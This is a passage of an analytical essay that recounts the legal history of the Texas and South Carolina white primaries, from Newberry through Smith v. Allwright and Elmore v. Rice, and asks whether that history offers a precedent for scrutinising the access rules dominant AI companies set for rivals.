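# White Primaries and Private Rules: Can a Dominant AI Developer Exclude Rivals While Obeying Neutral Law?

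## One-party elections and the question they raise for AI markets

A white primary was a party's nominating election open only to white voters. Democratic parties across the American South held them until the 1940s. Texas was the main battleground, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute, the research arm of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice there in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), but a private variant in one Texas county lasted until the Court decided *Terry v. Adams* (1953).

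Throughout those years, a Black Texan who had paid the poll tax could lawfully vote in the November general election. That vote had little effect, because the white primary in July had usually decided who would hold the office. The white primary is a possible precedent for AI markets because it was a closed private stage paired with an open public one. Companies in those markets write their own rules about who may buy chips, use a model, enter a test or reach users through an app.

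### Why the primary decided the office

A primary decides only which candidate will carry a party's name in the general election, which fills the office. Where two parties are about equally strong, someone who can't vote in either primary still gets to choose in November between two candidates who might win.

Texas law required any party that had drawn more than 100,000 votes at the last general election to nominate by primary. The primary was held on the fourth Saturday in July. If nobody won a majority, the top two met in a run-off on the fourth Saturday in August. Each primary ballot carried a pledge to support the winner. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this pledge morally binding but probably not legally enforceable. In November every qualified voter, Black or white, could choose among the party nominees and any independents, or write in another name.

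The November election formally decided who took office, but only one party in Texas could win it. The Texas Politics Project, a University of Texas site, traces this to the Republican Party's association with the Civil War and Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention in the South that followed it. Texapedia, an online reference on Texas politics, also describes how, from the 1870s, white Democratic clubs in several East Texas counties used fraud, intimidation and killings or beatings to drive Black voters out of politics, even where Black residents were the majority. By 1900 the state had one-party rule. Removing Black voters had weakened the only rival party, which made the Democratic primary the only election that mattered.

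The Republican Party offered little alternative to voters shut out of the Democratic primary. Its first statewide primary, in 1926, drew about 15,000 votes, compared with more than 820,000 in the Democratic one. R. B. Creager, who led the party for much of the period, preferred a small party that he could control. According to Texas Monthly's *Great Moments in Republican History*, he at one point persuaded the Democratic legislature to make a Republican primary nearly impossible.

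The best numbers come from a lawsuit by Lonnie Smith, a Houston dentist who sued two election judges for refusing him a Democratic primary ballot in 1940. His lawyers compiled returns going back to 1845 from almanacs and newspapers. In the papers reproduced in the Fifth Circuit's *Smith v Allwright Transcript of Record* (1942), both sides agreed that Democratic nominees for Congress, the Senate and governor had won every race since 1859 "with two exceptions". That claim is slightly too strong, since the lawyers' own tables show that Edmund J. Davis, a Radical Republican, was elected governor in 1869. But it holds up well for the twentieth century, when a Democrat won every governor's race from 1900 to 1940 and the best Republican showing was 41% in 1924.

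Turnout shows how Texans viewed this. The table gives votes for governor in years without a presidential election, with primary votes taken from the first round.

| Year | Democratic primary | General election | Primary votes per general-election vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 678,491 | 177,355 | 3.8 |
| 1922 | 589,926 | 407,528 | 1.4 |
| 1926 | 821,234 | 265,507 | 3.1 |
| 1930 | 833,442 | 314,962 | 2.6 |
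| 1934 | 994,011 | 437,077 | 2.3 |
| 1938 | 1,115,485 | 485,288 | 2.3 |

More Texans were eligible to vote in November than in the Democratic primary, since the general election was legally open to Black Texans, but far fewer did. In presidential years turnout was nearly equal, and in 1924 it was higher in November. This fits the same explanation, because the presidency was the only office the Democratic primary did not fill. (Texas even voted for the Republican Herbert Hoover in 1928.) The Texas Politics Project reports that general-election turnout overtook primary turnout for good only in 1962, after a Republican had won a Senate seat.

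People in politics at the time openly treated the primary as the election that mattered. On 30 November 1940, more than three weeks after Senator Tom Connally's re-election, his office had no returns from the vote. According to a note in the Fifth Circuit record, a clerk there explained that the general election "doesn't count in Texas". Campaigners for women's suffrage acted on the same understanding in 1918, when they asked the governor for a bill letting women vote only in primaries. Such a bill needed only simple majorities and the governor's signature, whereas full suffrage needed a constitutional amendment. As the Austin Public Library explains, primary voters in a one-party state already had an effective voice in who took office.

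### A worked county

A hypothetical county shows how the exclusion could change a result. The county has 10,000 voters, all of whom vote whenever they are allowed to, and two Democrats, A and B, are running for the same office.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 white voters | 3,600 | 3,400 |
| 3,000 Black voters | 500 | 2,500 |
| All 10,000 voters | 4,100 | 5,900 |

B wins by 1,800 votes in a primary open to everyone, but A wins by 200 in a white primary. As the Democratic nominee, A then faces a Republican with no following in November. Suppose all the white voters and the 500 Black voters who like A vote for A, while the other 2,500 Black voters vote Republican in protest. Every voter in the county can vote in November and the count is honest, but A wins by 7,500 to 2,500 even though 59% of the voters prefer B.

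Texas law made it hard for B to run again in November. Independent candidates needed signatures from voters who swore they had not taken part in a primary for that office, and the state's courts interpreted the rule to bar anyone who had voted in the party primary from appearing on the printed ballot as an independent. B could still win on write-in votes, but would have to keep a large share of the 3,400 white voters who had supported B and had just pledged to support the primary's winner. If those who left B stayed home, B would need to keep 1,601 of the 3,400. If they voted for A, B would need to keep 2,501, or nearly three in four.

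Black voters in this county favour B by 2,000 votes, so excluding them changes the winner only when A's lead among white voters is smaller than that. Even when the winner would be the same, the exclusion changes how candidates behave, because neither A nor B has any reason to ask a Black voter for support.

### The law that was supposed to prevent this

Two amendments to the US Constitution, adopted after the Civil War, are relevant to the county. The Fourteenth (1868) forbids a state to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". The Fifteenth (1870) forbids the United States or any state to deny or abridge a citizen's right to vote on account of race. Both limit government, and they apply to any conduct that US law attributes to government, which lawyers call state action. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in *Terry v. Adams* that a court has to find that the state "has had a hand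 in it".

Justia's *State Action* notes that in two early cases the Supreme Court seemed to think Congress could also protect the vote against private interference. By the 1920s, however, the Court had for many years read both amendments as forbidding race discrimination by the state but not by private bodies (Klarman 2001, *The White Primary Rulings*). On that reading, the amendments plainly applied to a legislature that barred Black voters, but not to a club that did so.

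Texas Democrats said their party was a private association that people had joined voluntarily, so its members could choose who else belonged. The Texas Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that a right to organise a party would be a mockery without the right to decide its membership. This argument has some merit, because a party that cannot turn away its opponents will have trouble standing for anything. But Klarman points to questions that made the matter hard, including whether elections are a public function for which the state is responsible no matter who runs them.

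A neutral rule names no excluded party and applies to everyone on its face, whatever its effect. The Texas poll tax of 1902 was neutral in this sense because it burdened poor voters of any race. The state's 1903 primary law also never mentioned race, but Texapedia reports that people widely understood it to bar Black voters after an amendment let county party chairmen set voting qualifications. A neutrally worded state law can still be unconstitutional. In a case about a short registration window that mainly affected Black voters, Frankfurter wrote that the Fifteenth Amendment nullifies "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination" (quoted in Wiki Law School's *Constitution of the United States/Fifteenth Amend./Section 1 Right to Vote*).

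The white primary itself openly discriminated by race. The party resolution that kept Smith out in 1940 admitted "all white citizens." The law of the general election was neutral and treated Black and white voters alike in November, but by then the primary had largely decided the outcome.

### How an AI company reaches its customers

An AI product depends on several things that its maker often does not own. It needs compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models, which most companies rent from a cloud provider. It also needs a model. A few companies train their own frontier models (the most capable at a given time), and many others pay to use one through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another company's model or service. Buyers want to know how good and how safe the product is, so it needs evaluation through benchmark scores, a place on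 a public leaderboard or perhaps a certificate. Finally, it needs distribution through the app stores, messaging services and office software that people already use. At any of these points, another company may set the terms of entry and may also sell a competing product.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for treating the white primary as a precedent can be stated as five premises, each with one version for elections and one for AI.

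1. One stage settles the outcome in practice, whatever formal steps follow. This is the decisive stage. In Texas it was usually the Democratic primary. In the county at issue in *Terry v. Adams* it came earlier still, in a private club's vote, and Justice Hugo Black called the later elections "perfunctory ratifiers" of a choice already made. In the AI version, a company's prospects turn on whether it gets chips, access to a strong model, a good evaluation or a place in a widely used app, and later sales to the public largely follow from that.

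2. A private body controls entry to that stage. For elections this was the party. For AI it is a chip supplier, a cloud provider, a model developer, the operator of a leaderboard or the owner of an app, or several such companies acting together.

3. The body's rules shut some out. The Democratic resolution did it by race. An AI company's rules may do it through terms of service, supply contracts, testing procedures or conditions of certification. They may name a kind of business, such as firms that build competing models, or name nobody at all.

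4. The later, public stage is open to all, so law that looks only there finds no fault. The election judges whom Smith sued made this their defence. A nominee had no standing in government, they pleaded in the Fifth Circuit record, until all qualified voters had chosen that person in November, and Smith was free to vote then. In the AI version, any company may lawfully offer its product to the public and any customer may buy it. An authority that examines only those sales sees an open market.

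5. Law should therefore examine the decisive stage. For elections, this meant applying to the primary the same tests for discrimination that applied to the general election, which is what the U.S. Supreme Court did in 1944. For AI, it would mean examining the private rules on compute, model access, evaluation and distribution wherever one of them settles who can compete.

The last premise is a claim about what law ought to do, so it does not follow logically from the other four, which describe how a process works. In the voting cases, the Fifteenth Amendment filled that gap. It already prohibited denying citizens the vote because of race, and the dispute was over where and to whom that prohibition applied. The AI version still needs a legal rule defining which exclusions are wrongful. A company can lose access to a model because it competes with the model's owner, has not paid, or has broken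 a safety rule, and all three exclusions would satisfy the first four premises equally well.

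## Texas, 1923–1944: from a statute to a party rule to Smith v. Allwright

Between 1923 and 1944, Texas Democrats barred Black voters from their primary under three successive legal forms, the last of which came before the U.S. Supreme Court twice. Each form excluded the same people, but who made the rule and what authority they claimed for it changed. Because the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments limit only government, a rule was more likely to survive in court the less the legislature had to do with it.

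| Who made the rule | Claimed authority | Ruling in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Legislature, 1923 | Its power to make law | Unconstitutional (1927, unanimous) |
| Democratic state executive committee, for the 1928 primaries | A statute of 1927 | Unconstitutional (1932, 5 to 4) |
| Democratic state convention, May 1932 | The party's own right to choose its members | Lawful (1935, unanimous) |
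| The same convention resolution, enforced in 1940 | The same right | Unconstitutional (1944, 8 to 1) |

### Was a primary an election?

Two years before the first of these rules, a case about campaign spending had put the constitutional status of primaries in doubt. Federal law capped what candidates for Congress could spend to win nomination and election. A federal court in Michigan had convicted Truman Newberry, a Senate candidate, and sixteen others of conspiring to break the cap. Their lawyer, Charles E. Hughes, argued that "elections" in the Constitution meant the final vote. He said that primaries did not exist when the framers wrote the word, and that if Congress could regulate primaries, it could also abolish them. The government answered that in many states the nomination was "the most important and decisive act" in choosing an officer.

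Hughes won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Newberry v. United States* (1921). Justice James McReynolds treated primaries as "in no sense elections for office", only a way for a party's adherents to agree on whom to support. But the precedent was shaky. According to teaching material from Oxford University Press, the justices all agreed to reverse the conviction but split 5 to 4 on whether Congress could regulate primaries. McReynolds also had a second ground, which was that a later amendment could not rescue a law that was void from the start. Congress had passed the spending cap before the Seventeenth Amendment let voters choose senators.

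The ruling mattered to Black Texans because the Fifteenth Amendment protects the right to vote. If a primary was not an election, a state could argue that refusing someone a primary ballot did not deny that right.

### 1923: the legislature's own rule

In May 1923 the Texas Legislature passed a law under which "in no event shall a negro be eligible to participate" in a Democratic primary. The law required election officials to throw out any ballot a Black voter cast. L. A. Nixon, a Black Democrat in El Paso, tried to vote in the primary of 26 July 1924. The election judges refused him under the statute, and he sued them for $5,000.

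The election judges replied that the matter was political and not for a court to decide. Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court in *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927), called the objection "little more than a play upon words". He wrote that for two centuries hardly anyone had doubted that a person could sue over private damage caused by political action. The reasons that let a voter recover for being denied a vote at a final election also applied to a primary "that may determine the final result".

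In the short remainder of the opinion, Holmes held that Texas had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting citizens by colour in a statute. He found it hard to imagine a plainer violation, so he saw no need to consider the Fifteenth Amendment. The Court also didn't have to decide whether a primary counts as an election, the question *Newberry* had raised, because equal protection applies to state laws on any subject. But since the fault lay in a statute that named Black voters, the obvious next move for the Texas legislature was to repeal it.

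### 1927: a statute that handed the choice to a committee

The legislature did so within three months. Declaring that the decision had created an emergency, it repealed the ban and replaced it with a new article, also numbered 3107. Every party, "through its State Executive Committee", now had the power to set the qualifications of its members and decide who could vote in its primary. The new article was a neutral rule, since it did not mention race, but it did forbid parties to exclude anyone for former political views or for belonging to another organisation.

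The Democratic executive committee then resolved that white Democrats who took the statutory pledge, "and none other", could vote in the primaries of July and August 1928. Nixon tried to vote, was again turned away and filed a second suit.

The election judges now had a better defence. They argued that a party was a voluntary association and, like any other, could choose its members. The 1927 statute, they said, only restored a power the party would have had without any legislation, and the Constitution no more governed the use of that power than it governed admission to a golf club. Nixon's lawyers answered that Texas had regulated parties so thoroughly that they had become agencies of the state. On this view, a party could still define its beliefs but could not turn away a person who held them.

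Cardozo, writing for five justices in *Nixon v. Condon* (1932), declined to decide between these positions and asked only which body inside the party had made the rule. If a party has any inherent power over its membership, he reasoned, that power rests with its convention, where it announces its platform. The executive committee, made up of a chairman and one member from each of 31 senatorial districts, was "a committee, and nothing more". The election judges' lawyers conceded that the convention had never voted to exclude Black Texans. The committee could therefore have got its power only from the statute, and its members had acted "not as the delegates of the party, but as the delegates of the State".

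Cardozo tested this by supposing that the convention voted to admit Black voters and the committee disagreed. Under Article 3107, the committee's resolution would still bind the election judges until the committee itself withdrew it. Since the committee could defeat the party's wishes, its power did not come from the party.

This is delegation in the strict sense, in which government gives a private body the power to make a binding decision. Once Cardozo found such a delegation, the Fourteenth Amendment applied as it had in *Herndon*. He also contrasted the committee's work, which affected government's capacity to function, with the private concerns of "the directors or agents of business corporations". Anyone who uses the case against a company has to address that contrast.

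McReynolds and three colleagues dissented from Cardozo's opinion. McReynolds wrote that the 1927 law "withholds nothing from any Negro". In his view, it recognised a power that parties already had, and an executive committee normally speaks for its party between conventions. Nixon had not alleged that this committee had defied the party's members. McReynolds also warned that if statutory recognition turned a committee into an arm of the state, the same reasoning would apply to social clubs, corporations and churches organised under state charters.

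That warning has some force, because nearly every organisation operates under some statute. But Cardozo treated an agency as an organ of the state only to the extent that its authority was "independent of the will of the association". Members of an ordinary club can overrule their committee, whereas Texas Democrats could not overrule theirs under Article 3107.

### 1932: the party convention makes the rule

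Cardozo had placed the inherent power in the convention, which more or less showed the party how to proceed. The Court decided *Condon* on 2 May 1932. On 24 May the Democratic state convention, meeting in Houston to pick delegates to the national convention, resolved that all white citizens qualified to vote should be eligible for membership.

The rest of the sentence differs between sources. The version that reached the U.S. Supreme Court entitled members to take part in the party's "deliberations", while the version the Texas Supreme Court quoted made them eligible for "participation in the primaries". Nobody seems to have treated the difference as significant, although only the Texas court's version mentions the primary.

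The state executive committee may still have been involved in the exclusion. In *County Democratic Executive Committee Ex Rel. Bexar County v. Booker*, a Texas appeals case of 1932, the majority upheld the convention's resolution, but a dissenting judge complained that it had skipped over one of the plaintiff's allegations. According to the plaintiff, on 14 June the committee had used Article 3107 to declare the resolution valid and had ordered that county chairmen receive it. If that was true, the exclusion still relied partly on the statutory power that had failed in *Condon*.

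On 19 July 1934, W. G. Bell and E. L. Jones Jr., two Black voters from Jefferson County, asked the Texas Supreme Court to order some 200 officials, from the governor to local election judges, to let them vote in the Democratic primary nine days later. They had voted for the party's candidates in November 1932 and offered to take any pledge it required of its members.

Chief Justice Cureton refused them in *Bell v. Hill*, probably the fullest judicial defence of the white primary as a private matter. He began by arguing that people join a party freely and may leave it "for any cause, good, bad, or indifferent", and that no department of government creates it. The First Amendment and the Texas Bill of Rights both protect the right to assemble for political ends, and Cureton held that this right had to include control over membership. The state could pass laws to keep a primary honest, but it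 could not choose the party's members or appoint a committee to do so.

Cureton therefore disagreed with Cardozo's reading of the 1927 statute. Cureton thought the statute left the power in the party and merely named the committee as the party's instrument. If the legislature had meant to take the power from the convention, he thought the statute was void under the Texas constitution.

This was a stronger claim than the one in *Condon*, where the defenders had said that Texas left parties alone. According to Cureton, even a legislature that wanted Black voters in the primary could not have made the party admit them.

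Cureton relied heavily on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, and quoted him for pages. One of the quoted passages is hard to reconcile with the result. Tocqueville called freedom of association "a necessary guarantee against the tyranny of the majority". He reasoned that a party that becomes dominant controls all public authority, so its opponents need some base of their own, but in Texas the dominant party was the one seeking the protection.

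### Grovey v. Townsend: the Court agrees

In the same month, a man named Grovey asked Townsend, the Harris County clerk, for an absentee ballot in the Democratic primary. Townsend refused because Grovey was Black, and Grovey sued for ten dollars. Texas allowed no appeal for such a small sum, so the case went straight from a local justice court to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court ruled for Townsend, even though he sent no lawyer.

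Justice Owen Roberts wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court in *Grovey v. Townsend* (1935). Earlier cases had dealt with a statute and then with a committee that drew its power from a statute. In *Grovey*, the party's own representatives had acted at a convention, and Roberts wrote that their act "upon its face is not state action". He then addressed five arguments to the contrary.

Grovey's main argument was that Texas controlled the primary so completely that the people running it were state officers. Voters needed the same qualifications as in the November election, officials took the same oath, and the same courts heard disputes over the result. Roberts accepted these facts but countered that the candidates paid for the primary and the party supplied the ballots and counted the votes. He gave great weight to *Bell v. Hill*, which he believed had settled that Texas could not dictate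 a party's membership.

Roberts dealt with three of Grovey's other arguments more briefly. Grovey said that the Texas Bill of Rights, as the state's courts now read it, violated the federal Constitution, but Roberts found no support for this in the Texas decisions. Roberts also rejected the argument that the convention was a creature of the state because a statute fixed its date, since Democrats had apparently held conventions long before that statute existed. Finally, he reasoned that if the national party had never voted to exclude Black members, the state convention had at most usurped the national party's authority, and Texas was not responsible for that.

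The remaining argument was that the primary decided the election. The case had come up on a demurrer, a motion that takes the facts in a complaint as true but denies that they amount to a legal wrong, so the Court had to assume that a Democratic nomination in Texas was equivalent to election. It held that this made no difference. Roberts wrote that anyone who said exclusion from the primary made the November vote useless was confusing "the privilege of membership in a party with the right to vote". Under the ruling, the state had to answer for the general election and "need have no concern" with the party.

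In 1935, nine justices accepted that a private body controlled the stage that decided the outcome and that it excluded people by race, yet they found no constitutional violation. Four of the five premises in the argument set out earlier were in place, but the justices rejected the fifth, that the decisive stage should be subject to legal review.

### How good was the private-association argument?

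The best case for the party combines *Bell* and *Grovey* with a later brief by the attorney general of Texas and two colleagues. In *Smith v Allwright Brief Amicus Curiae*, Mann, Fairchild and Barcus (1943) asked whether any court would stop the state's 540,565 adult Black citizens from forming a party and admitting nobody else. They argued that Texas's roughly 400,000 Mexicans and 300,000 Republican voters could do the same, and they saw no reason to treat white Democrats differently.

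The party could also say that it was privately funded. In 1916 the Texas Supreme Court had struck down a law that made counties pay for primaries, reasoning that the state "knows no parties, and can know none". After that, candidates paid for the primaries.

A further argument was that if the Constitution gave every qualified voter a right to take part in the primary of a party that always wins, the party would also be unable to turn away people who rejected its principles, and its nominees might not share them. Mann and colleagues also asked whether the right would begin after one victory or only after a long run of them, and whether a single defeat would end it. They asked what would happen if a party won statewide but lost in some districts, and how anyone could tell, after many years, whether it was still the same party. These are good questions, and anyone who writes a legal rule that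 depends on dominance has to answer some version of them.

The argument about principles is weaker than it looks, because nobody was asking the party to admit its opponents. Nixon was ready to take the statutory pledge, and Bell and Jones had offered to take any other pledge. The Fifteenth Amendment rules out race as a ground for refusing a voter, but it leaves a party free to insist on loyalty or belief.

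In practice, the party was testing voters' race rather than their beliefs. S. E. Allwright, the election judge who turned Lonnie Smith away, testified that he let any white citizen who came to the polls vote without question. Mann and colleagues replied that a judge was entitled to presume that a man who offered to vote was a Democrat, but Allwright did not presume this of Smith. Article 3107 also forbade the party to refuse anyone for past political views, so a white man who had always voted Republican could join by taking the pledge, while a Black Democrat could not.

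The point about money was true of cash. But the statutes also let the party use the state's voting booths and ballot boxes, required county tax collectors to supply lists of qualified voters, and put the winners' names on the November ballot.

The comparison with other groups assumed that all of them would be doing the same thing. Black Texans could have formed a party and nominated candidates, but that would not have let them decide who became governor.

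### Classic: a stolen primary in New Orleans

The ruling that unsettled *Grovey* had nothing to do with Black voters, as the history site Heyburn Collections points out. On 10 September 1940, Louisiana Democrats held a congressional primary. Federal prosecutors charged the election commissioners in one New Orleans precinct with altering 83 ballots cast for one candidate and 14 cast for another, and counting them all for a third. Federal law made it a crime to deprive citizens of rights secured by the Constitution. The trial court dismissed the charges, relying partly on *Newberry*, because if a primary was not an election, no such right could be at stake.

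The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Classic* (1941). Justice Harlan Fiske Stone started from Article I of the Constitution, which says the people shall choose their representatives in the House. He held that this right covers a primary if state law has made it an integral part of the procedure for choosing representatives, or if the primary in fact "effectively controls the choice."

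Louisiana met both conditions. The state paid for the primary and regulated it in detail, and its law largely shut candidates who lost it out of the general election. A Louisiana court had ruled that voters could not write in a loser's name. On the facts, the indictment alleged that the Democratic nominee in this district had won every general election since primaries began in 1900. For voters there, the primary was thus "the only stage of the election procedure when their choice is of significance".

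According to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Classic*, Stone dealt with the obstacle of *Newberry* by arguing that the earlier Court had been deeply divided. He also answered Hughes's point that the framers had not foreseen primaries. They had not foreseen the telephone either, yet nobody doubted that Congress's power over interstate commerce covered telephone calls.

*Classic* was the first of these cases to give legal weight to the primary as the decisive stage of an election, but it did not settle the white primary, and Stone's opinion did not mention *Grovey*. Stone did not need to find state action because the Article I right to choose members of Congress holds against private individuals as well as states. The Fifteenth Amendment still required state action. Louisiana also accepted that the New Orleans voters were entitled to vote, whereas Texas Democrats denied that Smith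 was a member of their party.

### Smith v. Allwright, step by step

Smith sued soon after *Classic*. In his amended complaint, which is in the Fifth Circuit record, he called the election judges "administrative officers of the State" and the primary "statutory", a theory the Supreme Court had left open in *Condon* and rejected in *Grovey*. Both lower courts ruled against him because *Grovey* bound them. Thurgood Marshall and William Hastie then took the case to the Supreme Court. The election judges did not appear, so Texas's attorney general and the chairman of the state Democratic committee defended the rule, though neither was a party to the case.

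Mann and colleagues argued that *Classic* was different because Louisiana ran and paid for its primary and Texas did not. But they conceded that a Texas election judge who miscounted votes for Congress in a Democratic primary might also face federal prosecution. This concession was awkward because it suggested that the primary might be public enough for the Constitution to protect a vote once cast, yet private enough for the party to refuse the voter a ballot because of race.

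Justice Stanley Reed delivered the opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court on 3 April 1944. He first held that federal courts must judge for themselves whether an exclusion is public or private, or the Constitution would have no uniform meaning. The Court was therefore not bound by *Bell v. Hill*, which had called this exclusion private, and *Grovey* lost one of its main supports.

Next he took from *Classic* the rule that the Constitution secures the right to vote in a primary of this kind without discrimination by the state. He reasoned that because the primary and general election form a single process, deciding who may vote in a primary is a state function, and a state that leaves the decision to a party is delegating that function. He did not claim that the unity of the two elections made the exclusion of Black voters any more the state's doing.

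Everything then depended on whether Texas had done that, and Reed went through the election code. The table groups the provisions he cited.

| Part of the process | What Texas law required or allowed | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Party officers | Voters elected county chairmen, committee members and convention delegates. The state convention chose the state executive committee. | 3118, 3134, 3139 |
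| Holding a primary | Parties with over 100,000 votes had to nominate by primary, on fixed dates. | 3101, 3102 |
| Voters | Primary voters had to pay the poll tax. The state executive committee could set membership qualifications. | 2955, 3107 |
| Polling | County committees chose the presiding judges, who had powers similar to those of general-election judges. The state's absentee system applied. | 3104, 3105, 2956 |
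| Money | Candidates shared the cost, and statutes limited or fixed many of the fees. | 3108, 3116 |
| Ballots and equipment | Law set the form of the ballot and the pledge. Parties could use the state's booths and boxes, and county tax collectors supplied voter lists. | 3109, 3110, 3120, 3121 |
| Counting | General-election rules on secrecy applied. Party committees certified the winners, and county clerks published the result and put the names on the November ballot. | 3122–3129, 3131 |
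| Disputes | State courts heard election contests and could order party officers to do their statutory duties. | 3142, 3146–3153 |
| November ballot | A large party's nominees could appear only if a primary had chosen them. Independents needed signatures from people who had sat out the primary. | 2978, 3159–3162 |
| Platform | A party could not press for specific legislation until its primary voters had approved. | 3133 |

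From this Reed concluded that the Democratic Party was "an agency of the State" when it decided who could vote in a primary. He limited this conclusion to the party's role in primaries and accepted that party membership may otherwise be no concern of the state. But in Texas only party members could vote in the primary, so the party's choice of members was the state's act.

He dismissed the point about money in two sentences. Louisiana paid for its primaries directly and Texas charged the candidates, but in both places the state compelled the arrangement. Courts would now apply the same tests for discrimination to primaries like this one as to general elections. The Texas rule failed those tests under the Fifteenth Amendment, which Holmes had not needed to consider, and the Court overruled *Grovey*. Klarman argues that the decision had a direct and immediate effect on Black voter registration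 in the South.

### Delegation and effect

Reed's opinion contains two arguments, and he never said whether either would have been enough without the other.

Reed's opinion in Smith v. Allwright rests partly on the source of the party's power. Texas law imposed duties on the party, and those duties made it an agent of the state. This applies Cardozo's idea of delegation more broadly and less precisely. Cardozo could point to a single sentence in a statute that gave the power to the committee that used it. That statute, Article 3107, was still law in 1944, but it named the executive committee, and the party convention had made the rule at issue in Smith. Reed looked instead at the whole primary system. He reasoned that a state that requires a primary and lets the party decide who votes in it has delegated that decision, whichever party body makes it.

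The other argument concerns the exclusion's effect on the election. Texas required this procedure and built its November ballot from the results, which limited voters, "practically speaking", to the names on it. Reed wrote that the state thereby "endorses, adopts and enforces" the party's discrimination. A state could not cancel a constitutional right by "casting its electoral process in a form" that let a private organisation discriminate.

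Two hypothetical cases show how the arguments from delegation and effect differ. If Texas had repealed every article in the table and the Democrats had gone on holding a whites-only primary whose winner always took office, the argument from delegation would have had very little support. The argument from effect would also have been weaker, since Reed's sentence starts from what the state requires and prints, but the injury it describes would have been just as bad. If Texas had instead kept all its statutes and had two evenly matched parties, delegation would have been as complete as before, even though a Black voter would have had a real choice in November. Texas actually had both the statutes and a one-party system, so Reed could use both arguments without ranking them. The Court later faced the harder case in *Terry v. Adams*, where a private club acted with no state law behind it.

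Reed originally wrote in the opinion that a state may not deny a man "the great privilege of choosing his rulers" because of his colour. The U.S. Supreme Court later changed this to "the great privilege of the ballot". It gave no reason, but the new phrase is narrower, because someone can vote in November and still have no part in choosing who rules.

### Roberts's dissent

Only two members of the *Grovey* Court were still sitting in 1944. Stone, by then Chief Justice, had joined *Grovey* but later wrote *Classic*, and he voted with Reed. Roberts, who had written *Grovey*, dissented alone.

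Justice Roberts objected to the Court overruling *Grovey* nine years after deciding it unanimously, but he did not defend the decision on its merits. Texas had not altered its statutes and the party had not altered its resolution, so nothing separated the two cases "except the names of the parties". He compared decisions treated this way to "a restricted railroad ticket, good for this day and train only". The Court had already overruled three cases that term, and he saw no assurance that later justices would not overrule *Smith* too.

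He objected even more strongly to the suggestion that *Classic* had already implicitly overruled *Grovey*. The government's lawyers in *Classic* had told the Court that the two cases were compatible. If the justices had meant to overrule *Grovey*, he argued, they should have said so openly instead of leaving lower courts to follow a precedent that was no longer good law.

Reed answered that the legislature can fix a mistaken reading of a statute, but only an amendment or the Court itself can correct a mistaken reading of the Constitution. He listed fourteen decisions since 1937 in which the Court had overruled earlier ones. That is a fair reply on the power to overrule, but it doesn't answer Roberts's factual point. In 1935 Roberts had examined much the same election code and concluded that the party was private and the state kept its elections honest. Reed concluded that the code made the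 party a state agency. He could rely on *Classic*, and seven of the justices now on the Court had taken no part in *Grovey*.

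## South Carolina and the Jaybird Association: exclusion without any state law

In *Smith v. Allwright*, Justice Reed relied on the Texas election code to show that the Democratic Party was acting for the state. That suggested a state could avoid the ruling by having no such code. Within two weeks, Governor Olin Johnston of South Carolina called the legislature into special session. In less than a week, it passed 150 acts repealing every statute that mentioned primaries, and it began the process of deleting the one reference to them in the state constitution.

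Johnston told legislators that the repeal was necessary "to maintain white supremacy in our Democratic Primaries". His speech is reproduced in LDF's *Elmore v. Rice Records and Briefs* (1947), a set of court papers from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's archive. But the repeal also left the primary without any state law to protect it against fraud.

The party's convention met on 17 May 1944 and wrote nearly all of the repealed provisions into its own rules. It struck out references to statutes and removed the word "election" from all but four rules. Anyone a local club refused to enrol now had to apply to the party's county chairman instead of a judge. As before, only white Democrats could vote. South Carolina thus had a whites-only primary that no statute required and whose winner always took office.

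### George Elmore's case

On 13 August 1946 George Elmore, a qualified Black voter, asked for a primary ballot in Richland County. The managers turned him away because he was not an enrolled white Democrat, and he sued them and the county committee. The two sides did not dispute the facts. Every governor, state legislator and member of Congress whom South Carolina's voters had elected since 1900 had been the Democratic nominee, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Elmore v. Rice* (1947). In 1946, 290,223 people voted for governor in the first primary and 23,326 in the general election, a ratio of about twelve to one. (Another brief in the same file prints 26,326, which would make it eleven to one.)

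The party's lawyers argued that Elmore had no more right to vote in its primary than to vote for the officers of the Forest Lake Country Club. Elmore's lawyers, led by Thurgood Marshall, replied that the August ballot included a House seat, and that under *Classic* the right to choose members of Congress does not depend on state action. But that right covers only federal offices, so it could not by itself open the contest for governor. Elmore's lawyers also argued that choosing public officials is a state function no matter who performs it, and that repealing the statutes had not changed what the primary did.

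Judge J. Waties Waring ruled for Elmore on both grounds in July 1947. Klarman explains that the repeal had arguably removed the legal link between the primary and the election, but that *Classic* also covered a primary that in practice controlled who was elected, as South Carolina's still did. Waring called it "pure sophistry" to suggest that repeal had materially changed the state's politics. He added that it was time for South Carolina "to rejoin the Union", according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Elmore v. Rice*.

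The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld Waring that December in *Rice v. Elmore* (1947). Judge John Parker wrote the opinion. According to Klarman, the Senate had rejected Parker for the Supreme Court in 1930 partly because the NAACP objected to his statements against Black suffrage. Parker now held that party officials who take part in the state's election machinery are state officers "de facto if not de jure", as quoted in LDF's papers. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and other Deep South states that had been considering repeal dropped the idea.

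One link between the party and the state had survived the repeal. South Carolina printed no official ballot for the general election, so the parties printed their own, and the Democrats sent theirs to every polling place. The state therefore still accepted ballots in November that listed the candidates chosen in the party's white primary. A judge who wanted to limit Parker's ruling could point to this link.

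The party next created separate classes of membership by race and required primary voters to swear that they supported racial separation in social life, religion and education. It had picked a principle that would offend most of the Black voters who might join, though the oath taken alone was neutral, since anyone could swear it. Defenders of the Texas party had said that a party needed the power to turn away people who rejected its principles, and the oath looked like a use of that power.

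At least six county committees ignored the oath and began registering Black voters, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia. Waring struck down the oath in July 1948 and threatened to imprison anyone who defied his order. The party asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider *Rice v. Elmore*, and the court refused in *Baskin v. Brown* (1949). It reasoned that a state cannot escape the Constitution by letting a party take over part of its election machinery. On that view, a party running the decisive election presumably has no more freedom to set such an oath than the state would have in a general election.

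### A vote in May

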